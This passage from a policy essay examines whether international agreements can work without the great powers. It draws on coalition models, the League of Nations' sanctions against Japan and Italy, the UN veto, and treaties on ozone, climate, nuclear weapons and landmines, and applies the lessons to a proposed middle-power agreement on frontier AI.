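Members could pay outsiders to join instead of punishing them for staying out. In the ten-state example, a fourth member loses 1.5 by joining three others, but its action gives those three a combined benefit of 3, so they can pay it the 1.5 and still be better off. But if the three have paid in advance, any one of them would gain 2.5 by leaving and only 1 by staying, because the remaining states would still find it worthwhile to act. Payments can therefore widen an agreement only if the payers have some other reason to stay.

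Dividing the money can also make an agreement unstable. In Nordhaus's example, three regions share a gain of 300 equally. Any two can propose taking 110 each and leaving the third with 80, and the third can then win one of them over with another offer. He would therefore rule out payments among members, with an exception that excuses the poorest countries from the obligations.

An AI body's payments would work best on states whose membership matters and that would join for a modest sum. A fund for testing centres might attract India or Indonesia. Norway and its partners couldn't pay the United States or China to give up frontier development, because both governments expect it to be worth far more than anyone could offer.

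### Starting small and deep

Supporters of starting with a few states and adding others later can cite Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who argued in 1998 that agreements which start small tend to become deeper. Gilligan illustrates their reasoning with eleven states ranked from most to least keen on cutting pollution. If all eleven join and vote on a common rule, the middle state, number six, gets the rule it prefers. If only the first five join, number three gets the rule it prefers, which is stricter. The others can join later, when they are ready to accept the stricter rule.

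Gilligan objects that the result comes entirely from making every member follow the same rule, which many treaties, including the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, don't do. When states can accept different obligations, a reluctant member doesn't weaken the others' commitments, and excluding it only loses whatever it would have contributed. He recommends inviting every state that matters from the start. In his bargaining game, though, one refusal restarts negotiations for everyone, so a state can't refuse and still benefit from the others' cuts. This rule works much like a participation clause, and real governments would find it just as hard to stick to.

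Later research is compatible with both views. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups do negotiate shallower trade agreements at first, but expect this problem to disappear in follow-up agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the dilemma too simple, because an agreement can be deep in some respects and shallow in others. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which a coalition that starts small can keep growing if its members cooperate only partially.

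Whether an AI agreement should start with only the keenest states probably depends on the rule. Companies want one test before release, not thirty, so members have to agree on a common version, and a hesitant government can weaken it for everyone. For a rule like that, it makes sense to start with the keenest states. Other duties can vary with what a country has, so states with large data centres could report on their chips while Kenya reports incidents in its hospitals.

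But the case for starting small assumes that the keenest states have a substantial amount of risky activity to cut, and the keenest signatories of AI declarations host very little frontier development. They can quickly agree on a strict limit for training because it would restrict almost nothing they do, which is also why it would make almost nobody safer. Agreeing on a strict test for products sold in their markets would be more useful.

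### Which assumptions fit AI

The basic assumptions of Barrett's model fit AI fairly well. No world government can compel the United States or China, restraint requires them to give something up, and people elsewhere benefit from it whether or not their own governments helped. The model fits less well in assuming that governments know the benefit of acting. Governments disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is. In the ten-state example, a government that puts *b* at 0.2 instead of 1 would think a cost of 2.5 worthwhile only if at least 13 states joined, so it would see no point in an agreement even among all ten. Scientific assessments could change that government's mind, and an international body can produce them without the United States or China as members.

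Like the leakage formula, the model adds up each state's contribution, which is wrong for risks that depend on the single most dangerous system. A partial agreement can't prevent those risks, but states have no reason to free-ride, because a state that refuses to join destroys the benefit it hoped to enjoy. Each state would join if it trusted the others to do the same. That would be encouraging if every government saw the danger the same way, but a government that expects to control a superintelligence thinks it will win by continuing to build one.

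The simple model also leaves out secret cheating. As a rule of thumb, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the most stable AI agreement is the one that gives the least advantage to the first state to break it. Gan works out what this requires when two rivals have agreed to pause, and finds that inspectors don't have to catch every violation. At the start of the pause in his example, a 32% chance of catching a violation in time is enough to deter cheating.

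But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that cheats would need 12 months to catch up at the start but less than six after two years. Inspectors have to work faster as a result, and after about 19 months monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. Doubling the cost of monitoring would rule out the agreement from the start, while halving it would extend the agreement to almost 32 months. These numbers are illustrative, but middle powers could help sustain an agreement between the superpowers by making monitoring cheaper. The Netherlands could help trace chip-making machines, and national safety institutes could develop cheaper inspection methods and train inspectors whom both sides would accept.

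## The League of Nations and its absent great powers

Economic models can show why an agreement without the most powerful states might fail, but not how much their absence contributed to an actual failure. The League of Nations is the best-known historical case. It was the first permanent international organization for keeping the peace and lasted from 1920 to 1946. On paper, its members could impose severe penalties on an aggressor. President Woodrow Wilson did more than anyone to create the League, but the US Senate refused to approve the peace treaty containing its founding Covenant, and the United States never joined.

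The League failed to stop the wars of the 1930s partly because some great powers were absent, which mattered especially for trade sanctions. But its strongest members also left some of their own power unused.

### How the League was supposed to stop a war

Every member had one vote in the League's Assembly, but a smaller Council handled most crises. The leading members had permanent seats on the Council, and the Assembly elected members to the other seats, which grew from four to 11 by 1936. *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, published by the U.S. State Department, gives the full rules.

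Article 5 of the League Covenant required the agreement of every member present for most decisions, although a majority could settle questions of procedure. Even a small Council member could therefore block action. Article 15 made an exception for formal reports on a dispute, where the votes of the disputing states didn't count. If the other Council members all agreed on a report, League members promised not to go to war with a state that complied with it. If they didn't agree, each state could do what it thought right.

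Article 16 required all members to cut off trade and financial relations immediately with any member that went to war in breach of the Covenant. The Council could recommend military force but not order it. The article also required members to stop citizens of non-member states from trading with the aggressor. Stopping American companies would have meant a naval blockade, and British governments did not want to fight the United States over its trade with a third country. The Assembly later proposed a narrower wording, which never took effect, but it would still have required members to stop trade between residents of non-member states and residents of the aggressor state.

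### Who belonged, and when

| Power | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Never | – | – |
| Japan | January 1920 | March 1933 | March 1935 |
| Italy | January 1920 | December 1937 | December 1939 |
| Germany | September 1926 | October 1933 | October 1935 |
| Soviet Union | September 1934 | – | December 1939 (expelled) |

The seven great powers, including Britain and France, which belonged from the start, were never all members of the League at once. Six were formally members for about six months from September 1934, but Japan and Germany had already given notice of withdrawal, and Germany had stopped taking part. By the end of 1939, only Britain and France remained of the seven.

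The great powers were absent for different reasons. Germany asked for membership on equal terms in 1919, and the Allies made it wait. According to the U.S. State Department, Japan, Germany and Italy left to free themselves from the Covenant's obligations. The Soviet Union lost its membership two weeks after it attacked Finland. Only the United States stayed out for the League's entire existence, so only its absence might explain the failures of the others.

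### Greece and Bulgaria, 1925

In October 1925 border guards exchanged fire on the Greek-Bulgarian frontier, and within days Greek troops had occupied part of Bulgaria. Bulgaria appealed to the League, whose Council met in Paris on 26 October and gave both governments 60 hours to pull back their troops. Greece complied, British, French and Italian officers observed the withdrawal, and Greece later paid compensation.

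The historian Nicholas Mulder counts this as a success for the threat of sanctions. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he said that small countries such as Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925 chose to back down because they remembered the wartime blockades. *Revisiting Interwar Global Economic Governance*, which reviews his work, goes further and credits the threat with dissuading the Greek dictator, Theodoros Pangalos, from invading. His troops had already crossed the border, so it is more accurate to say that the threat cut an invasion short.

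The United States, Germany and the Soviet Union were outside the League at the time, but their absence made no difference. Greece was small and depended on imports by sea. Britain, France and Italy wanted the fighting to stop, and they had reached a settlement with Germany at Locarno only days before the first shots.

Greece had been the victim in a similar case two years earlier, in 1923, when Italy bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu. Mussolini denied that the League had any authority in the matter, and the great powers made Greece pay Italy. Italy was a founding member with a permanent Council seat, but membership evidently did little to restrain a great power, while a small state obeyed when the great powers agreed.

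### Manchuria, 1931 to 1933

Japan also had a permanent Council seat when its army began to seize Manchuria, in north-eastern China, on 18 September 1931. China first appealed under Article 11, which allowed the Council to take any "wise and effectual" action but still counted the votes of the states involved. In October, 13 of the 14 Council members voted to ask Japan to withdraw by mid-November. Japan voted against it, so the resolution had no legal force.

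The United States cooperated with the League more than a non-member had to. An American diplomat sat with the Council for part of its discussions that October. Japan objected, but the other members treated his invitation as a procedural question, which a majority could decide. An American general then served on the League's commission of inquiry under Lord Lytton. In January 1932 Secretary of State Henry Stimson announced that the United States would not recognize Japanese gains made by force, and League members adopted much the same position two months later.

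On 24 February 1933 the Assembly found against Japan over Manchuria. Only Japan voted no, and its vote didn't count because this time the Assembly was acting under Article 15. The members set up a committee to coordinate their refusal to recognize the Japanese regime in Manchuria, but they imposed no sanctions. A month later Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League, and it kept the territory.

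The unanimity rule had delayed a verdict, which took 17 months, but it can't explain why no action followed. American absence explains part of it. The United States was Japan's largest customer, so an embargo without it would have left a large share of Japan's exports untouched. But President Herbert Hoover opposed economic sanctions because he thought they would lead to war. If his government had belonged to the League, it could have argued against them from a seat on the Council. Britain didn't want sanctions either. It had trade and colonies in Asia to protect and was in a financial crisis.

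### Sanctions on Italy, 1935 and 1936

In October 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia, another League member. Within days the Council found Italy in breach of the League's Covenant, and on 18 November about 50 states imposed sanctions. They stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods, and they withheld some war materials that came mainly from League members.

*Efficacy of Trade Ban*, a press report from that October, quoted a Financial News estimate that states outside the sanctions could absorb less than a third of Italy's exports, so leakage of those exports seemed manageable. But the members had not banned sales of coal, steel and oil to Italy, whose lorries, tanks and aircraft ran on imported fuel.

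The United States produced two-thirds of the world's oil, according to Brandon University's *Collective failure*, and American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold. They rose from a low level, though. *America and Oil Sanctions*, a newspaper report from February 1936, put the American share of Italy's petrol imports in 1934 at only 6.6%. American companies mattered less for what they normally sold to Italy than because they could replace whatever League members stopped selling. (Lubricants were an exception, since most of Italy's already came from the United States.)

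A League committee of experts studied in February 1936 whether an oil embargo against Italy would work. It found that a worldwide embargo would take three to three and a half months to become fully effective. The committee concluded that an embargo by the sanctioning states would also work if the United States held its oil exports to their normal level before 1935. If the sanctioning states acted alone, the embargo would only make oil more expensive and harder for Italy to buy.

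Ristuccia, in *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, tested this with monthly trade data and found that everything depended on what "normal" meant:

- If American companies had supplied their average monthly amount of crude oil since 1930, about 2,000 tonnes, Italian industrial production would have fallen by 80%.
- If they had matched their best month, about 11,400 tonnes, it would have fallen by 28%. Mussolini's government could have avoided nearly all of that by raising the price of oil relative to wages.

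In a working paper, Ristuccia concluded that an oil embargo by the League alone would have failed. But the paper covered only crude oil, and Italy had little refining capacity and bought most of its fuel already refined. He changed his verdict in the published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), which also covered fuel oil and the residues from refining. He found that the embargo could have succeeded without the United States joining it, but only if the United States had kept its exports of each product at peacetime levels. The later version is the better guide because it covers more of what Italy used.

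Neither version shows that an embargo would have saved Ethiopia. The League's experts estimated that Italy had at least 700,000 tonnes of oil in stock and that its forces in the war zone used at most 30,000 tonnes a month. At that rate the army had enough for almost two years, if it took priority over factories and civilian drivers. An embargo adopted when the experts reported would also have taken full effect only in mid-May, after Italian troops had entered Addis Ababa on 5 May.

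Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that such sanctions would have forced him to leave Ethiopia "within a week". The remark comes from the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter and is hard to reconcile with those stocks. He may have meant that he would have lost his nerve, but nobody could have counted on that.

Germany's absence mattered as well as that of the United States. Its membership had ended less than a month before the sanctions began, and it supplied more than 40% of the coal Italy needed while they lasted. Ristuccia thinks that with German coal, existing stocks and less heating, Italy would have survived a coal embargo too.

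Some governments seem to have pressured the American oil companies directly. *American Trade with Italy* cites a Daily Mail correspondent who wrote in November 1935 that certain sanctioning states had threatened to move their orders from Standard Oil to suppliers in Romania and Russia unless it stopped exporting to Italy. But Italy's trade minister later wrote that all the large oil companies in the country had promised to keep supplying it even under an embargo. The League never imposed one, so the companies never had to choose between Italy and their customers in the sanctioning states.

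### Absent Americans or unwilling Europeans

*Do Sanctions Work?*, The Nation's review of Mulder's book, presents the strongest sanction, an oil embargo, as out of the League's reach. The United States had never joined the League, and the Senate refused to give President Franklin Roosevelt the power to stop oil exports. Mulder wrote in the New Statesman that American companies could have supplied Italy even under a League embargo.

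Ristuccia puts most of the blame on Britain and France. Both wanted to keep Italy as an ally against Hitler and to preserve the League for use against him later. They chose sanctions strong enough to anger Italy but too weak to stop it, which left the League discredited and Italy on Germany's side. In December 1935 the British and French foreign ministers secretly drew up a plan to give Italy large parts of Ethiopia. When Anthony Eden, who had since become British foreign secretary, proposed oil sanctions in March 1936, ministers in both countries blocked them.

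Britain could also have closed the Suez Canal, which Italy used to send troops and supplies, without depending on American oil companies. The Admiralty believed that closing the canal and blockading Italy would be enough to defeat it. The British and French governments ruled this out because it might have led to war.

That is good evidence that unwillingness was the main cause in the Italian case. American absence weakened the economic measures and gave reluctant ministers an excuse. But the two causes weren't independent. A British government that expected American help might have been readier to risk its fleet in the Mediterranean while Japan threatened its colonies in Asia, and American politicians could point to European hesitation. The Manchester Guardian argued at the time that a League oil embargo would strengthen those Americans who didn't want their country to supply an unjust war.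 Ristuccia thinks Britain and France could have persuaded Washington to join, but he presents this as a personal opinion.

Mulder points to a different factor, the size of the target. Threats worked against Greece and Yugoslavia, but Japan, Italy and Germany had the industry and population to prepare for a blockade. In his doctoral thesis, *The Economic Weapon* (2019), Mulder argues that fear of sanctions pushed all three to become self-sufficient and to challenge the existing order sooner. Harrison (2023), reviewing the book that followed the thesis, finds its argument largely persuasive and describes how these governments planned quick victories and aimed at territories with the food and fuel they lacked. It is hard to know how much fear of sanctions added to ambitions they already had.

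Mulder sees a similar danger in American limits on China's access to advanced chips. He told the Hoover Institution that sanctions get their force from interdependence, so a country that cuts economic ties with a rival also gives up leverage over it. He was discussing one superpower's trade policy rather than an AI safety body, but the middle-power agreement on superintelligence would use export controls in much the same way, and its drafters already expect the superpowers to develop their own chip supply chains.

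### Health, drugs and labour

In History News Network's *Columbia professor Susan Pedersen wins prize for history*, the historian Susan Pedersen is quoted as saying, "People remember the League primarily as a security system that didn't work." She thinks this memory is fair but incomplete. Her review essay, summarized in Legal History Blog's *Pederson, Back to League of Nations* (2007), covers research on the League's many other tasks, including protecting minorities and overseeing former German and Ottoman territories.

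The League could often cooperate with the United States on technical work even though the United States was not a member. The League's health organization had an office in Singapore that collected reports of plague, cholera and smallpox from ports across Asia, so that other ports could prepare. It also set international standards for medicines such as insulin, so doctors in different countries could prescribe comparable doses. The US Surgeon General sat on its Health Committee, and the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, paid a substantial share of the health organization's costs.

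Cooperation on drugs was less smooth. The American delegation walked out of a League conference on opium in 1925 because it considered the proposals too weak. It came back for a stricter convention in 1931, which limited narcotics manufacture to medical and scientific needs, and the United States ratified it. That convention had a well-chosen minimum participation clause. To take effect, it needed 25 states to join, including any four of eight named countries important to the drug trade. The United States was one of the eight, but it could not have blocked the convention alone.

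The International Labour Organization (ILO), which the peace treaty created alongside the League, drafts conventions on working conditions. Governments, employers and unions all have votes. The United States joined in August 1934, after Congress declared that membership would bring no obligations under the League's Covenant. By 1939 the ILO had an American director. The United States could join the part of the League system it found useful because the founders had given the ILO its own constitution.

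A separate structure didn't always get the United States to join. The League's Permanent Court of International Justice also had its own treaty, and American judges served on it. But in January 1935 the Senate rejected membership when a vote of 52 to 36 in favor fell seven votes short of the required two-thirds.

According to *American Power and Interwar Internationalism*, the United States' absence from the League makes it easier to separate American power from other support for international bodies. The League's technical work shows that this other support was considerable. It doesn't show that these bodies could have done as well without Americans, because American experts and money supported them even when the US government did not take part.

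### A pact that everyone could sign

The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 had the membership that the League lacked. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, and Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister, negotiated it. Its members gave up war as an instrument of national policy and promised to settle disputes peacefully. All seven great powers joined, along with more than 50 other states. The pact had no council, inspectors or penalties, which is largely why joining was so easy. Japan, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union all broke it within 11 years.

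The Kellogg-Briand Pact was of some use because its broad promise gave League members and outsiders a common text to appeal to. The United States had signed it, unlike the Covenant, and an American diplomat sat with the Council over Manchuria to discuss it. Stimson cited the pact when he refused to recognize Japan's gains, and the Assembly cited it against the Soviet Union in 1939. But the pact left the United States free to trade with an aggressor. *Neutrality, Sanctions, and Outcasting* discusses how Washington tried to reconcile the pact with its traditional neutrality, which conflicted with economic sanctions.

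### Why the United Nations has a veto

The governments that designed the United Nations wanted stronger enforcement than the League's, and they wanted the United States and the Soviet Union as members from the start. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the voting rule at Yalta in February 1945. Each of the Security Council's five permanent members (Britain, China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States) could veto any decision that wasn't procedural.

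At the San Francisco conference a few months later, smaller states led by Australia tried to limit the veto. Senator Tom Connally, one of the American delegates, tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of them and said they would be doing the same if they defeated the veto. The smaller states gave way, and the US Senate, which had kept the country out of the League, approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

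The new rule removed one weakness of the League, because a small Council member could no longer block action alone. The Security Council could also order sanctions that bound every UN member. According to Tocqueville 21's *The Paradoxes of Liberal Peacekeeping*, Mulder regards the Charter's inclusion of economic sanctions as the final victory of their supporters over the defenders of neutrality.

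The permanent members of the UN Security Council gained a protection that the League had denied them. Under Article 15 of the League's Covenant, Japan couldn't vote down the report against it. Under the UN Charter, a permanent member has to abstain when the Council merely recommends a peaceful settlement of its own dispute, but it can veto sanctions or force against itself. It can also veto its own expulsion, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1939. None of the five has ever withdrawn. But the veto also means that a country attacked by one of them can't expect the Security Council to punish the attacker.

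## Later treaties that major states stayed out of

The UN's founders won over the great powers by giving them a veto. Governments have since made many treaties on narrower subjects without offering anything comparable, and some of these treaties went ahead without a state whose conduct mattered greatly. The results varied widely. China joined the treaty on the ozone layer within three years after it took effect, while no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban on nuclear weapons.

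The same questions apply to each treaty: who was absent, what the members gave up, what the outsiders then did, and whether they did it because of the treaty. The treaties' rules for entry into force differed greatly.

| Treaty | Needed to enter into force | In force since | Major states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | 1970 | France and China (until 1992), India, Israel, Pakistan |
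| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption | 1989 | China (until 1991), India (until 1992) |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty, 1996 | All 44 states on a list | Not in force | United States, China, India and others |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change, 1997 | 55 states, including industrialized ones with 55% of that group's emissions | 2005 | United States |
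| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | 40 states | 1999 | United States, China, Russia, India |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | 50 states | 2021 | All nuclear-armed states |

### Trade bans and a fund for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans and to clean electronics. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* credits the treaty with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, and every UN member now belongs to it.

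The first members of the Montreal Protocol included the United States and the European Community, which made most of the world's CFCs, although people who want to start with a willing group often cite the treaty. To take effect, it needed members that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, which would have been hard to reach without either of them. China and India were the important absentees. They used few CFCs in 1987, but nearly two billion people lived there and few yet owned a refrigerator, so their use could grow.

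UNEP's *Article 4* required members to restrict trade with non-members in stages. They had to ban imports of the original CFCs and related gases from non-members from January 1990, and exports to them from January 1993. They also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and to stop importing those products from non-members. A non-member could avoid the bans if a meeting of the members found that it complied fully and it had supplied the data to prove it.

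The treaty limited each country's consumption. Its original text defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports (FCDO, 1990), so a member couldn't meet its limit by closing a CFC factory and buying the same gas abroad.

Members also offered outsiders benefits for joining. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to meet the limits, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to help them pay for the change. It was to have $160 million for its first three years, plus up to $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991, and South Korea and India followed in 1992, all before the export ban began.

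The timing fits both explanations, so it doesn't show whether the bans or the money did more. Taiwan is a clearer case because it got nothing from the fund. It couldn't join, since most governments don't recognize it as a state, but it phased out the chemicals anyway, mainly to protect its exports.

But the treaty asked states to give up fairly little, since chemical companies were already developing substitutes. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* explains that researchers call a problem "benign" when the states involved want the same thing, and that some of them see ozone as a benign problem for the European Community. The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that trade bans and payments can bring in states that are only mildly reluctant, but much weaker evidence that they can bring in a state that would have to give up something it values highly.

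### Kyoto without the United States

The Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of 37 industrialized countries and the EU. China and India joined the treaty, but it did not limit their emissions. In July 1997, five months before negotiators finished the text, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

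The US refusal gave Russia a veto, because the treaty could take effect only if the industrialized countries that ratified it had produced at least 55% of the group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States had produced 36% and Russia 17%, so the rest could reach only 47% without them. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the EU had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. Ratifying cost Russia almost nothing, because its emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry and it could hope to sell the unused part of its allowance.

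Australia, which had stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol alongside the United States, ratified it in December 2007, as soon as a new government took office. Its target allowed emissions to rise by 8%.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2011 they were nearly a fifth above the 1990 level. That December, the government gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that meeting the target would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, and he complained that the treaty didn't cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. Canada avoided this penalty by leaving, because it would have no target in the next period.

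In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2011), Aichele and Felbermayr looked for the leakage that critics had predicted. They used data on trade among 40 countries in 12 industries between 1995 and 2007, and calculated how much carbon dioxide the exporting country had emitted to make the goods. When a country with a Kyoto limit bought from a country without one, the emissions from making those imports were about 8% higher than they would have been without the limit, and the goods were about 3% more carbon-intensive.

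The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Using year-to-year changes gives an estimate of 2%, which Aichele and Felbermayr treat as a lower bound. Leaving out China and the formerly communist countries gives 3%, and comparing averages before and after ratification gives 10%. The effect was strongest in industries such as basic metals and paper, while wood products seemed unaffected.

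The leakage rate is the share of members' emission cuts that reappears elsewhere, and none of these figures measures it. Suppose a country's imports from outsiders contained 108 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, but would have contained 100 million without the treaty. If the treaty cut the country's own emissions by 80 million tonnes, the leakage rate is 10%. If it cut them by only 20 million, the rate is 40%. Aichele and Felbermayr couldn't say which rate is more accurate, because their method doesn't measure how much Kyoto reduced emissions at home. Most of the earlier simulations they cite put leakage between 5% and 40%, though one went as high as 130%.

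A gloomier finding, from slides by Felbermayr (2018), is that Kyoto reduced the emissions countries produced on their own territory but did not affect their carbon footprints, which count the emissions behind everything a country consumes. If so, members largely replaced dirty production with dirty imports. This may be too pessimistic, because the study could have missed a real effect and its data end in 2007, a year before the targets began to apply.

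The Kyoto Protocol counted emissions in the country where they were released, while the Montreal Protocol counted the ozone-depleting chemicals each country used. An AI coalition faces a similar choice. If it restricts only models trained on its territory, its hospitals and banks have a reason to buy foreign ones instead. If it applies the same rules to every model used there, developers gain nothing by moving abroad.

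The Kyoto Protocol had no trade measures against outsiders, and it didn't change the behavior of the largest ones. China's emissions rose sharply, mainly because its economy was growing fast. American emissions began to fall after 2007, but the recession and cheap natural gas explain most of the decline.

### Non-proliferation before France and China joined

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. The treaty allows five states to keep theirs: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. France and China nevertheless stayed out until 1992, by which time around 140 states had joined.

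France announced in 1968 that it would behave as though it were a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Yet in 1976 it agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, but abandoned the deal two years later under American pressure. China denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly and, by most accounts, gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s.

Still, the great majority of members kept their promise. They could keep it without France and China because their security depended far more on the United States and the Soviet Union, which had both joined the treaty and put pressure on their allies. In the 1970s, for example, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. The treaty therefore supports the view that two superpowers can hold an agreement together while lesser powers stay out, but it offers little evidence on whether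 lesser powers can do the same while the superpowers stay out.

France and China gave up no weapons when they joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Cold War had ended, and inspectors had just discovered that Iraq, a member, had a secret nuclear weapons programme. China also wanted to repair its reputation after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. The large membership probably made staying out more embarrassing, but it had been growing for two decades without persuading either government to join. India, Israel and Pakistan could join only by giving up their weapons, and none of them has joined.

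### A test ban that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. It can't enter into force until all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear reactors have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

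The negotiators wanted to ensure that no state had to give up testing while a rival continued. In practice, their rule gave North Korea a veto over a treaty that more than 170 states have ratified. India objected in 1996 that the rule pressured it to accept a text it had already rejected, so the rule may have hardened India's refusal, which it was meant to prevent.

The states that signed began monitoring before the treaty took effect. A preparatory organization in Vienna runs a network of about 300 stations that detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles. When North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, the network was only about half finished, but more than 20 stations recorded the small explosion. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon consistent with a North Korean test. The network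 also detected the country's five later tests.

The United States has long paid about a fifth of the organization's budget, even though the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. A government may refuse to bind itself and still pay to find out what its rivals are doing. That is encouraging for a body that wants to monitor AI, but AI training is harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in neighbouring countries, so monitoring stations can detect it without help from the state that is testing. A training run sends no such signal across a border, and satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not which model is being trained there.

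The monitoring also has a legal limit, because inspectors may visit a suspected test site only once the treaty is in force. Detection also didn't stop North Korea from testing nuclear weapons.

Between 1999 and 2025, North Korea was the only state known to have set off a nuclear explosion. It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty caused. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped testing before it existed. France and China finished their last tests in 1996, just before they signed, which suggests they treated the treaty as a deadline. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then stopped, although neither has signed.

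### Landmines and the neighbour outside the ban

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may not use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), the treaty binds 162 countries, and 94 of them have finished destroying their stocks, which totaled more than 55 million mines. Another 35 states remain outside the treaty, according to a news agency report published by Boursorama, *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026).

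Annual landmine casualties fell from a rough estimate of 25,000 in 1999 to 3,300 in 2013, according to Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026). They have since risen to at least 6,929 in 2025, a figure that includes victims of other explosives left over from wars. Half of those casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty.

The United States followed much of the treaty for long periods without joining. It stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and refused to sign mainly because it wanted to keep mines to defend South Korea. President Obama limited their use to the Korean peninsula in 2014. Trump lifted the limit in 2020, Biden restored it in 2022 (though he sent mines to Ukraine two years later), and Trump lifted it again in 2025. According to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat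 in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), researchers have found evidence that American aircraft may have scattered antivehicle mines, which the treaty doesn't cover, in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026.

So the ban may have influenced American policy for a while, but it could not make the change permanent. A country that follows a treaty's rule without joining the treaty can drop the rule as soon as a new leader takes office.

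The first members to leave the Ottawa Convention all border Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal at the end of 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. The Polish government argued that humanitarian limits created a dangerous military asymmetry with Russia. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a Polish member of parliament, said there would be mines on Polish territory in any conflict, and the only question was whether they would be Russian "or also our own". Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, more than a quarter as many as all members have destroyed since 1999.

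A withdrawal takes six months, but a state at war can't complete one until the war ends. Negotiators wrote that rule to hold members to the ban when they would be most tempted to break it. It also gives a country that fears an invasion a good reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and reports that Ukraine has been making and using new mines. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament quoted by Último Segundo, said that his country can't remain bound when its enemy has no restrictions.

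Simone Wisotzki of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt fears that other members in danger will copy the five. So far the treaty looks weakened but not bound to collapse. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined, Lebanon during a conflict.

Finland's withdrawal from the mine ban is awkward for the Call for Control, which Finland's president helped to launch eight months later. The two positions are consistent because the Call isn't binding. But if a binding agreement followed, a member whose armed forces had come to depend on AI might leave it for the same reason that Finland left the mine ban.

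### A nuclear ban that only the unarmed have joined

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the closest parallel to an AI agreement without the United States or China, because only states outside the treaty have the weapons it prohibits. It has 75 members, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). Members gave up little by joining, since nearly all of them had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

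No nuclear-armed state has disarmed in response to the ban. When the treaty's members opened their first review conference in New York on 30 November 2026, the president of the UN General Assembly told them that the world still had more than 12,000 warheads and that he expected the number to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals had expired in February. At the conference, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged the remaining states to ratify the ban (allAfrica, 2026).

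Rivalry among the nuclear powers explains their growing arsenals well enough that it would be unfair to blame the ban. Supporters expect the ban to work slowly, by making the weapons shameful, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make them. Members can also do some things without the nuclear powers. They have promised to help victims of nuclear testing, which matters to Kazakhstan and Kiribati, and they want to develop a way to verify disarmament, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Having a verification method ready could be valuable if the nuclear powers ever decided to disarm, but there would be no disarmament to verify until then.

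### What 224 studies found

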